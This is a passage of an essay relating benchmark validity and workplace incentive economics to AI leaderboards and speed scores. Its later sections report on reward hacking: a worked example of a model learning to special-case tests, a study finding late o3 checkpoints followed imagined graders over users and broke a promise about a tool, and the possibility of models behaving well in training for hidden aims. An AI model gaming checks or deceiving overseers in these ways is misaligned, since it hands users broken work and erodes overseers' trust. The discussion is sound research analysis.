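Bean and colleagues ask benchmark makers to first define the ability they want to measure and to stop other skills from affecting the score. A model that reasons well but puts its answer in the wrong format shouldn't lose marks for reasoning. The questions should also represent the whole range of the task. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score there is poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues also recommend checking for leaked questions, studying the model's mistakes, and explaining why the result matters.

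GSM8K does reasonably well by these standards. Its makers wrote new questions and explained what they were for, but they didn't analyse the models' errors, and later models did noticeably worse on fresh questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

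Freiesleben and Zezulka explain why the same score can support one of these conclusions and not the other. In their account, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws. A score, such as 80% correct on ImageNet's test pictures, supports a conclusion only together with some assumptions, and bigger conclusions need more assumptions.

- To expect about 80% on new pictures of the same kind, one has to assume that the test pictures played no part in building the model, that they are a fair sample, and that there are enough of them.
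- To expect similar results on other collections of pictures, one needs evidence from other collections. For ImageNet, that evidence supports the ranking much better than the score.
- To say that the model is good at classifying images in general, one also has to show that the task and the scoring rule capture what that means.

ImageNet's scoring rule is a weak point. In the main contest, a model made five guesses and got full marks if any of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would get full marks, while a list of other schnauzers and plausible street objects would score nothing.

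Claims that a language model can reason or understand other minds also require a theory of what the ability is and how it would appear in a machine. Freiesleben and Zezulka don't think researchers have one they can rely on.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to enforce this kind of caution by questioning any paper that conflates a broad concern such as quality with a particular way of counting. It adds that a benchmark's popularity doesn't make it valid. Ritzer's argument would support a similar warning about grade averages.

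### Counting at Toyota

Some of Ritzer's critics argue that a workplace can be highly organized without following the McDonald's model. Titus Alexander's LSE blog post *Can McDonalds tell us anything about the value of the social sciences* (2023) offers Toyota, cooperatives and Wikipedia as alternatives.

Knust's *Going with the flow* describes the Toyota Production System as a way of assembling vehicles quickly by eliminating waste. But the system is also known for letting an assembly worker who notices a fault call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. Toyota accepts a temporarily lower count of cars to avoid passing on a defect.

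The company also learned from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan after the Second World War. The Deming Institute's *Reflections on the Fabric of the Toyota Production System* quotes Shoichiro Toyoda, a former president of Toyota, as saying in 2005 that "Deming is the core of our management." Deming wanted managers to measure their processes closely to find out what was going wrong, but he told them to abolish numerical quotas for workers.

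Toyoda was accepting a medal named after Deming at the time, so his tribute isn't independent evidence that the methods worked. The contrast with fast food is also less clear-cut than Alexander suggests. Knust praises McDonald's alongside Toyota because it teaches new employees to start cleaning whenever there is a lull. Toyota is still a useful counterexample to the idea that counting must push quality aside, because it counts cars but also looks for defects and acts on what it finds.

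### Two cooks and an inspector

A kitchen can do the same by inspecting burgers before counting them. The manager in the earlier example threw out every undercooked burger, but a real inspector will miss some. The inspection has to be surprisingly good for the count to rank the right cook first.

Suppose two cooks each work a shift of 480 minutes. The careful cook spends four minutes on each burger and makes 120, of which 2% are bad. The hasty cook spends three minutes and makes 160, of which 30% are bad. On average, the careful cook makes 117.6 good burgers and 2.4 bad ones, while the hasty cook makes 112 good ones and 48 bad ones. Ranking them by raw count again puts the wrong cook first, 160 to 120.

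Now add an inspector who throws out some of the bad burgers before the manager counts. If the inspector catches a share *c* of them, and never rejects a good one, the counts are

careful cook: 120 − 2.4*c*

hasty cook: 160 − 48*c*

| Share of bad burgers caught | Careful cook's count | Hasty cook's count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 160 |
| 50% | 118.8 | 136 |
| 80% | 118.1 | 121.6 |
| 90% | 117.8 | 116.8 |
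| All | 117.6 | 112 |

The two counts are equal when *c* is 40 ÷ 45.6, or about 88%. Below that, the manager still picks the wrong cook. An inspector who catches four bad burgers in five helps the kitchen a great deal, but the ranking is still backwards, and the manager can't tell that from the counts. If the inspector catches half, the hasty cook's 136 approved burgers include 24 bad ones, which are counted the same as the good ones.

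The 88% figure applies only to these two cooks. If half of the hasty cook's burgers were bad, an inspector would need to catch only 52% of the bad ones to put the careful cook ahead. A count measures quality only as well as its quality gate filters out bad work, and the gate has to be better when the workers are closer in the amount of good work they do. This is a problem for AI leaderboards, where the top few models are often close together.

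Coding benchmarks already check work before counting it. In a typical one, the model receives some software and a description of a fault, and writes a change to fix it. A program then runs automated tests on the result and counts the task as solved only if they pass. Counts of tokens or lines of code have no such check. If every model gets the same tasks, a model also can't raise its score as the hasty cook did, by rushing through more of them.

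A count of tasks that pass their tests can still include bad work. Suppose one model correctly solves 60 tasks out of 100 and reports that it can't solve the others. A second model solves 50 and submits a plausible but faulty change for each of the other 50. Perfect tests would put the first model ahead, 60 to 50. Tests that caught only 70% of the faulty changes would let 15 through, putting the second model ahead, 65 to 60. The tests have to catch more than 80% to rank the models correctly, and whether real tests do is an empirical question. Tests can also be too strict and reject a good solution because it works in a way their author didn't expect.

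### When there is no reliable gate

One objection is that many qualities have no test like this. A program can check whether code gives the right output, but it is much harder to check automatically whether another programmer will understand the code in two years. It is harder still to check whether an essay is original or advice is wise. Developers will count what they can check and may forget the rest. Better gates could worsen this by making the count look more trustworthy than it is.

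Part of the answer is that a gate doesn't have to be automatic. If experienced programmers can recognize code that is easy to maintain, they can inspect a sample of each model's work. In the kitchen, an expert who thoroughly checked 30 burgers from each cook would rank the cooks correctly on average, though they are so close that luck could easily reverse the ranking in such a small sample. A sloppy inspector who looked at every burger would tend to rank them wrongly day after day. If even experts can't recognize the quality, going back to their unaided judgement won't help either.

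Expert inspection is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use other AI models as judges. Hardt warns that these judges are biased in their own favour. Researchers can correct for this by comparing some of the verdicts with human ones, but AI judges still help least with the models that most need judging, which are new models at least as good as the judge. For these, Hardt reports that even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human verdicts.

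The best reply is to claim less. The last step of Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is to limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A company could report that its model passed the tests on 65 of 100 programming tasks, and let people who have read the code judge whether it is well written. Ritzer complained that the grade average had become the only measure of most students, but a company that reports a score this way doesn't present it as the only measure of its model. The report would be less striking in an advertisement than "the world's best coding model".

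## The case that a model's score is not a workplace incentive

A cook who takes burgers off the grill early to raise an hourly total is responding to an incentive, a reward or penalty that someone expects and adjusts their effort to. For an incentive to work this way, the cook must want something the manager controls, such as pay or an easier shift, and must know roughly how the manager counts output. The cook must also find work tiring or unpleasant, or there would be no reason to save effort. Finally, the cook must be able to move effort from one part of the job to another, such as from checking the meat to filling more buns.

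The employees on Meta's and Amazon's token leaderboards met all these conditions. It isn't obvious that an AI model taking a benchmark meets any of them. The model isn't paid, doesn't get tired, and usually never receives its score. Someone could accept every complaint about benchmarks so far and still deny that a benchmark affects a model the way a production count affects a cook.

### Paying for one task out of two

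*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of how counting distorts work. The two economists wanted to know why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure some of what their workers produce. One example is the dispute over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if teachers respond to money just as the supporters think.

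In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. Call the two amounts of effort *m* and *u*. The worker's cost depends only on the total, and each extra unit costs more than the last. If the employer pays a fixed wage plus a piece rate *a* for effort on the measured task, the worker maximizes

wage + *a* × *m* − cost(*m* + *u*).

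A unit of effort is equally burdensome on either task, but it earns the worker *a* on the measured task and nothing on the other. With any positive piece rate, the worker therefore puts all their effort into the measured task.

To explain why anyone would work on the unmeasured task, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't dislike all work. In their model, up to a point, a worker on a fixed wage is content to be busy and will divide the effort as the employer asks.

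Suppose a cook is content with 6 units of effort, and that going above or below this is as bad for the cook as losing pay equal to half the square of the difference. On a fixed wage, the cook puts in 6 units and, if asked, spends 3 on speed and 3 on care. The manager then offers a bonus of 2 for each unit of effort spent on speed. The cook increases the total until the added burden of another unit would match the bonus, which happens at 8 units, and spends all 8 on speed. If the value of the food is speed multiplied by care, it falls from 9 to 0, even though the cook is working a third harder.

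The result is this extreme because effort on the two tasks is interchangeable. In the more general version of the model, paying for one task can even help the other, if doing the first makes the second easier. When the tasks compete, the best piece rate (leaving aside measurement error) is

*a* = value of one more unit of measured effort − *d* × value of one more unit of unmeasured effort,

where *d* is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the two values are 10 and 12, and each unit displaces half a unit, the employer should pay 4. If each unit displaces a whole one, the formula gives −2, and a bonus for the measured task would do harm even though the task is valuable and the measurement is perfect.

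Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation of building contracts resembles Ritzer's point about standardized burgers. Contracts for commercial buildings often include a bonus for finishing on time, but contracts for remodelling a house seldom do, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial construction is more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check the quality. They also note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitor quality carefully.

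Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10% of sales, so extra sales were worth a great deal to the franchisee. The manager of a company-owned restaurant typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit, though the restaurants were otherwise very similar. McDonald's advertised the billions of burgers it had sold, but it was apparently quite careful about paying its own managers by the number sold. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that franchisees lose money if they let the business run down, whereas a manager on commission might neglect whatever keeps a restaurant valuable in the long run.

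There is some direct evidence that workers behave as the model predicts. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and secretly hired inspectors to check quality. An earlier version of the paper reports more than 2,200 data points from 126 workers. Workers gave up quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose basic pay was a flat rate. A plausible reason is that the others, whose basic pay already depended on output, had less attention left to shift from quality to quantity.

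### The windshield installers

The best-known study of piece rates, Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996), used 19 months of records on 3,707 installers at Safelite, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States. During 1994 and 1995, the company moved its installers from an hourly wage to a piece rate that averaged $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Safelite introduced the change gradually, so Lazear could compare many of the same installers under both systems.

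Output per installer rose by 36%, after allowing for the month and year. When Lazear compared each installer with their own earlier record, the gain was 20%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the same people doing more. Much of the rest came from a change in who worked there, because the piece rate made the job more attractive to fast installers than to slow ones.

Lazear's published version (2000) puts the total gain at 44%, compared with 36% in the earlier paper. Most of the difference may be arithmetic, because the earlier paper reports a coefficient of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale as 36%, when the exact conversion is 43%. Lazear and Shaw's later survey, *Personnel Economics* (2007), describes a rise from two windshields a day to three, with harder work and a different workforce each contributing about half.

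Sick leave shows the change in the workforce even more clearly. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60% after the switch, yet individual installers took about as much sick leave as before. The people who took the most had left, and people who took less had replaced them. Anyone who looked only at the company average would have thought that piece rates made installers healthier or more conscientious.

Safelite also had an unusually good way of dealing with bad work. A badly installed windshield tends to break soon, and the company knew who had installed it. That person had to redo the job unpaid, and pay for the new glass, before taking on any more paid work. The company also used a system where a randomly chosen colleague from the same shop did the repair unpaid, so careless installers had to answer to their workmates. This is stricter than the quality gate in the burger example, where the inspector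 only refused to count a bad burger, because a bad windshield left the installer or a colleague worse off than if the job had never come in.

Lazear writes that his data "unambiguously" refute the claim, which he attributes to sociologists and others, that paying by results may reduce output. That's a lot to conclude from one company, and he says the case for piece rates was especially strong there. Lazear and Shaw give examples of how paying by results can hurt a company. If a bank pays its staff by the number of loans they make, more of the loans may go bad several years later. They also cite a 2005 study by Freeman and Kleiner in which productivity fell after a switch from piece rates to salaries but profits rose, because the piece rates had interfered with other goals, such as keeping inventories low.

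An AI system's code can crash at once, which makes the fault as easy to spot as a defective windshield, or it can pass the tests and cause trouble only years later, as a bad loan can.

### Publishing a score and choosing by it

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developers adjust during training. Testing the finished model doesn't alter them, whatever its score. A cook who hears the hourly total may be proud or worried and work differently the next day, but a model's score can affect its later answers only if someone retrains the model or includes the score in the text it reads.

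People can still use the score to choose between models. A company might train ten and release the one that does best, and a buyer might pick from the top of a leaderboard. This selection works like the change in Safelite's sick leave, where the average moved although no individual had changed. The comparison isn't exact, because Safelite's installers could decide whether to stay, while models don't decide whether they are used.

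Selection by score has a predictable bias. Suppose that each model's score is its real quality plus some noise, that the two are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Then, for a model whose score is above average,

expected quality above average = lead in score × var(quality) ÷ (var(quality) + var(noise)),

where "var" is the variance, or the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is 3 points and that of the noise is 4, the fraction is 9 ÷ (9 + 16), or 0.36. A model that scores 10 points above average is therefore likely to be about 3.6 points better than average, and the other 6.4 points are luck.

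That is still useful to know, because under these assumptions the chance that the model is worse than average is only about 1 in 15. But if the company tests the model again on equally good questions with fresh noise, it should expect a lead of 3.6. The model will seem to have become worse since its release, and people may suspect cheating, even though the score dropped only because the company had picked a high one.

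The formula overestimates how much a lead reflects quality when whatever inflates a score tends to accompany poor work, as hurrying did for the hasty cook. Suppose the standard deviations are still 3 and 4 but the correlation between quality and noise is −0.75. The covariance is then −9, which exactly cancels the variance of quality in the numerator, so a 10-point lead is no evidence of higher quality. With a stronger negative correlation, the higher-scoring model would probably be the worse one. This could happen on a leaderboard even if no model had ever responded to it.

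### Training on a score

A score can change a model if developers use it as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters. The simplest method of this kind, a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE, uses a rule that is usually written

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* (*R* − *b*) ∇ log *π*(answer | task).

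Here *θ* stands for the parameters, and *π*(answer | task) is the model's current probability of giving the answer it produced. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction to move the parameters to make this answer more likely. *R* is the reward, *b* is a typical reward for comparison, and *η* sets the size of the step. The rule makes an answer more likely if its reward was higher than typical and less likely if it was lower.

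Suppose a model can either try to repair a software fault, which passes the tests half the time, or write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected outputs, which always passes. It starts out taking this shortcut 10% of the time. If a single parameter, the log-odds of taking the shortcut, controls the choice and the step size is 1, the first average update raises the 10% to about 10.4%. After fewer than 30 such updates, the model takes the shortcut more than half the time.

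A model can learn a shortcut without expecting a reward, wanting it, or knowing that there is one, even though from outside it looks like a worker who has found out what the boss counts. The reward is a number that the training software uses after the answer is finished. The model isn't saving itself effort either, because the training rule would favour a long and laborious shortcut just as much if it earned the same reward.

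The rule also can't strengthen a behavior the model never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think many models probably finish training without learning tricks that would have scored well, because they never tried them. A Safelite installer, by contrast, could read the new pay terms and start working differently the next morning.

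In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) thinks that the word "reward" has misled people, including experts, about what the rule does. He suggests calling it a "cognition-updater". If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin, each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognizing litter and reaching for it. Turner doubts that a clever robot would end up pressing the button itself, because its training has strengthened decisions about litter, not about the button. If it did foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cared about buttons, it would have a reason not to press it, since less litter would end up in the bin.

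Turner argues that training need not produce a model that wants reward, even though it selects for whatever gets the most reward. He compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, though people mostly want other things. He adds that training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a certain place, and the only red object is there, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

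The comparison with evolution shows that training a model on reward doesn't automatically make it want reward. It doesn't rule out that a model will come to want reward, and Turner doesn't claim that it does. Commenting later as TurnTrout on research into reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to test), he objects to comparing models with people who want money. People already want money, he points out, while a model is at first only updated by the reward. He accepts that the models in that research were trying to pass the tests, which he considers a problem in itself.

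### A model that has heard of graders

Turner wrote mainly with simpler systems in mind, and said he hadn't yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. This is a large gap, because a language model has been trained on text about exams, bonuses and AI training before it receives its first reward. It may therefore already reason about what a grader wants, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning.

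Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this in o3, an older OpenAI model. They took versions saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks implying that graders reward a certain style of code, while someone else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy got the same story with the preferences reversed. If a model cares what graders reward, the two copies should write different code. The measure was

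grader gap = how often the style appears when the grader favours it − how often it appears when the grader opposes it.

The gap tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed fairly flat and close to zero, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the model kept its promise depended on what it thought graders rewarded, much more so in the late version than in the early one.

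Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The difference is reassuring about the measure, but 33 points is already a large gap for a model that nobody had trained to cheat.

This is the best evidence that a model can come to treat a score somewhat as a worker does. The late versions of o3 acted on a belief about the scoring rule, even against the wishes of the people they were supposed to serve. The experiment doesn't establish that the model wanted reward for its own sake, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking in a way that leaves this open. The behavior also doesn't save effort, since either style of code is about equally easy for a model to write. The claim that a model can't anticipate a reward is therefore doubtful,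 but the multitask model still doesn't describe this behavior very well.

### Who is on the piece rate

The multitask model does describe the companies that build AI systems. They want customers and investment, they know how the benchmarks work, and they pay for engineers and computing time that they could use for other work. If buyers compare products by their scores, a month spent preparing for a popular benchmark may earn a company more than a month spent fixing faults that no benchmark covers. One would expect a company in this position to train its models on material that resembles the tests, and this practice is growing.

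Leaderboards strengthen the incentive because they reward relative position. Lazear and Shaw describe how big companies use promotion in the same way. When Jeffrey Immelt took over from Jack Welch at General Electric, his base pay rose from $1 million to $2.75 million, although his skill is unlikely to have grown that much overnight. In the theory they describe, the large salary is a prize that makes the people below compete for the job. The bigger the gap between winning and losing, the harder they try, but they may also put effort into undermining each other. The top place on a leaderboard is a somewhat similar prize, since a company can advertise it whether it leads by ten points or half a point.

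An AI company resembles a franchisee more than a restaurant manager because it owns its reputation, and customers can stop paying for a high-scoring model that is no good at their work. Engineers inside the company may not feel this loss as directly. If a manager sets a team a target on one benchmark, the team is in much the same position as teachers whose pay depends on test scores, even if the company would prefer a more useful model.

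In such cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom advise putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and offering strong incentives only in the first. An AI company could set targets for the people who raise scores and pay a fixed salary to others who read the model's work and look for faults. The second group would need enough authority to delay a release. Otherwise, the first group's targets would still determine what customers get.

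Benchmark makers have incentives too, since they presumably want other researchers to use and cite their work. Researchers are more likely to adopt a benchmark if it is cheap to run, a program can score it, and current models have room to improve on it. This may partly explain why so few of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, though the cost of building such tasks could also explain it.

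### Same symptom, different remedy

Someone who thinks benchmarks repeat the fast-food pattern can accept nearly all of this and reply that it makes little difference, because people who complain about calculability mostly care about the result. The buyer ends up with software that passes tests and doesn't work, whether the model games the tests because it wants the points, because training strengthened the habit, or because the buyer happened to choose a model that already had it.

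This reply is fairly strong, and an argument from Mallen and Shlegeris supports it. They argue that training strengthens whatever tendencies lead to the behaviour it favours, and that very different tendencies can do equally well. A model might seek reward directly, behave well in training so that its developers release it to pursue some other long-term aim, or have a patchwork of habits that each earn points in certain situations. All three could get the same score. A model whose only aim was to do what its developers intended could score lower if some of the tests were faulty, because it wouldn't try to satisfy the faulty ones.

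Lazear had the same difficulty at Safelite. He couldn't tell from total output whether people were working harder or better workers had joined, so he needed records of the same person under both pay systems. Similarly, AI researchers can test one model on fresh questions, compare versions from different stages of training, or give the model different information about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

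The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When selection is the problem, better measurement helps. If a longer test cut the standard deviation of the noise in the earlier example from 4 points to 2, a 10-point lead would predict 6.9 points of real quality instead of 3.6. But longer tests won't stop a company from neglecting whatever the tests leave out. To change that, customers have to reward something else, or the company has to change how it manages its staff.

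Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known remedy, a fixed wage, works because the worker has other reasons to do the job properly, but it doesn't carry over to training. The equivalent would be to give every answer the same reward. *R* would then always equal *b* in the policy-gradient rule, so the update would be zero and the model would learn nothing. To train a model with this rule, developers have to reward some answers more than others, so they need to make sure the higher rewards go to good answers. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention changing the instructions during training to match what the reward actually favours. If the tests reward a shortcut, the developer can tell the model that shortcuts are acceptable in that exercise, so that it doesn't also learn to ignore instructions.

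A model that has started to reason about its grader is harder to correct. Developers may penalize it for breaking a promise, but Højmark and colleagues warn that the penalty might only teach it that graders now reward honesty. It would then keep its promises as long as it thought someone was grading them.

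## Whether AI systems are scored on speed

The fast-food argument predicts that developers and buyers will score AI systems on speed or volume and treat more as better. Speed scores are easy to find. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a comparison of more than 250 models by an independent testing company, lists the minutes a model takes per task and the seconds before its answer begins. But it also has columns for cost and what the company calls intelligence, and a model that "tops the leaderboard" has usually come first in the intelligence column. Whether the prediction holds depends on how people use each of these scores.

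### What the scores count

Most headline scores measure accuracy, with a generous time limit or none, so a right answer earns the same credit whether it takes four minutes or forty. Artificial Analysis, for example, combines the results of several tests into a single index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in late November 2026 with 65 points.

Volume plays a smaller part. The token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon measured volume, as does Anthropic's figure for daily code per engineer, but none of these numbers helps a buyer choose between two models.

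Speed scores measure how fast a model produces text and how long the user waits for it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists the fastest version of Fable 5.1 at 66 tokens per second and the fastest version of Opus 5 at 57.

Cost per task is the inverse of a throughput metric, since 50 cents per task is the same as two tasks per dollar. On the November leaderboard, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 41 minutes per task. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and cost $3.68 per task, but it was nearly as slow, at 36 minutes.

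The last kind of measure is the length of the tasks that a model can complete. This is not a speed score, though it sounds like one because it is reported in minutes and hours.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the "50% time horizon" in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The paper gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes. This means that o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that o3 worked for 110 minutes or could work that long without help. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites MIT Technology Review's remark that people have often misinterpreted METR's chart of these horizons.

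METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR hires specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, asks them to finish as quickly as possible, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and records the successes. Finally, it fits a curve, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*k* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*))).

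Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 0.7, the model has about an 80% chance on a task that takes people half an hour, so its 80% horizon is about half an hour. On a task that takes people eight hours, its chance is about 20%.

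The model's own working time doesn't appear in the formula. METR doesn't publish it because it varies so much with the company running the model and how the agent is set up. METR does say that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Each run has a limit on time and tokens, but within that limit an agent gets the same credit for finishing in five minutes as in five hours.

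METR asks the human testers, not the AI systems, to hurry. The blog emptysqua.re illustrates its review of the 2025 paper with part of a Diego Rivera mural, in which a man in a suit watches factory workers. In METR's study, the specialists being timed are in the workers' position.

METR also counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a fast model can't reach a long time horizon by completing many short tasks.

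The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months.

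These hours are approximate. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data and found that the doubling time changed little under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

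An hour isn't a constant unit of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

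A week-long test task also differs from a week of someone's job. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These are real problems with the time horizon, but it doesn't reward haste.

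### Slower answers, higher scores

Ritzer's restaurant workers concentrate on speed because the chain has already determined the quality of the food. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer, have instead let each answer take longer so that it will be better.

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured this for Claude Fable 5.1, which users can run at five levels of effort. At the lowest, the model wrote 13.1 million tokens to get through the whole index and scored 58. At the highest, it wrote 143.7 million and scored 66. Eleven times as much text bought eight points, or about 2.3 points for each doubling. The last point was expensive. The second-highest setting scored 65 at $2.72 per task, and the highest cost $3.76, which is 38% more. (These scores can't be compared with the 65 for Fable 5.2, because Artificial Analysis elsewhere gives Fable 5.1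 only 53, presumably on a different version of the index.)

The more text a model writes, the longer the user waits. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* estimates the time per task by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its output speed. At 50 tokens per second, for example, a task that needs 120,000 tokens takes 40 minutes.

The technology news site The Decoder reports a similar trade-off between successive models. At its maximum setting, Claude Opus 5 took over 36 minutes per task, compared with 24 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On the November leaderboard, too, among the entries with a listed time, the ten with the highest scores all took more than 10 minutes per task, and the ten with the lowest scores all took less than nine.

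Taking longer doesn't by itself raise a system's score, though. Solar Pro 4, from the Korean company Upstage, was the slowest entry on that leaderboard, at 63 minutes per task, and it scored 14. The entry just below Fable 5.2 scored 62 at 14 minutes per task. Developers can also make the same model faster. Anthropic offers Opus 5 in a fast mode, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says runs at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed. Accuracy rankings reward computation that leads to right answers, and developers have often accepted longer waits to get them.

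Extra text earns no points on an accuracy test unless it improves the answer, as Solar Pro 4 shows. Computation is also a quantity, but comparing a model that writes eleven times as much to a Big Mac would make sense only if models were scored on the amount of text they produce.

The testers have also paid for these long answers. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from 2025, reports that Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 to test 12 reasoning models and around $2,400 to test more than 80 others. That is about $430 per reasoning model and less than $30 for each of the others. By 2026, a single run of the index with Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, according to The Decoder. The fast-food argument was partly that developers and testers use scores because they are cheap. Scores are still cheaper than having experts read everything, but testers who cared mainly about saving money would have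 tightly limited how much a model could write.

### Where speed does count

The clearest case of scoring by throughput is MLPerf Inference, a set of tests from the industry group MLCommons. It scores computer systems rather than the AI models they run. Chip and server makers run standard models on their own equipment and report how much work it does per second. Their results are valid only if the model's accuracy stays above a minimum.

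The accuracy floor greatly affects speed. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists a rate of 87,228 per second in the 2025 rounds for DLRMv2, a recommendation model, with a floor of 99% of a reference version's accuracy. With a floor of 99.9%, the rate was 48,666, or 44% lower. Without a floor, every company would have a reason to accept a small loss of accuracy, and then presumably a larger one.

MLPerf also separates total output from the wait for each answer. StorageReview reports that in one test, 288 NVIDIA chips running the language model DeepSeek-R1 produced 2,494,310 tokens per second in the "offline" scenario, where all requests are available at the start. They produced 1,555,110 in the "server" scenario, where requests arrive at irregular times and the system has to answer each one promptly. A restaurant can likewise cook more burgers per hour by grilling them in large batches, but then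 some customers have to wait.

Companies boast about these results much as Ritzer would expect. NVIDIA says that its newest system has up to 3.7 times the throughput of an earlier one, and The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each emphasizing the numbers that make its own products look best. But Ritzer's argument makes it reasonable to compare speed here, because everyone runs the same model and the rules limit how much worse it can get.

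Speed also matters to companies that host models for others, because several may offer the same freely available model, leaving customers to choose mostly by speed, price and reliability. A host could look faster than it is by giving a tester's requests special treatment. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* forbids hosts from identifying the tester's requests, sending them to reserved machines, or processing them in unusually small batches. Artificial Analysis also measures from separate test accounts and investigates if the results differ.

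A host can also speed up a model by quantization, which means storing its parameters less precisely. This may make the answers worse, much as the hasty cook's rushing left burgers undercooked. Artificial Analysis therefore checks the accuracy of some popular models at different hosts. Host rankings are probably closer than any other rankings of AI products to a contest between fast-food kitchens.

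Some tests of AI agents have a time limit, which may apply to human working time. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Speed was the right measure because METR compared how long participants took to reach the same result. The study was a pilot with a single task, so the speed-up may not be the same for other work.

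### An expert with a model

Companies also advertise AI as faster and cheaper than people. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval is an unusually clear example of what a speed or cost figure can leave out. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected work from 44 occupations, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Experts compared a model's version with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The headline score was how often the model's work won or tied, and Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%.

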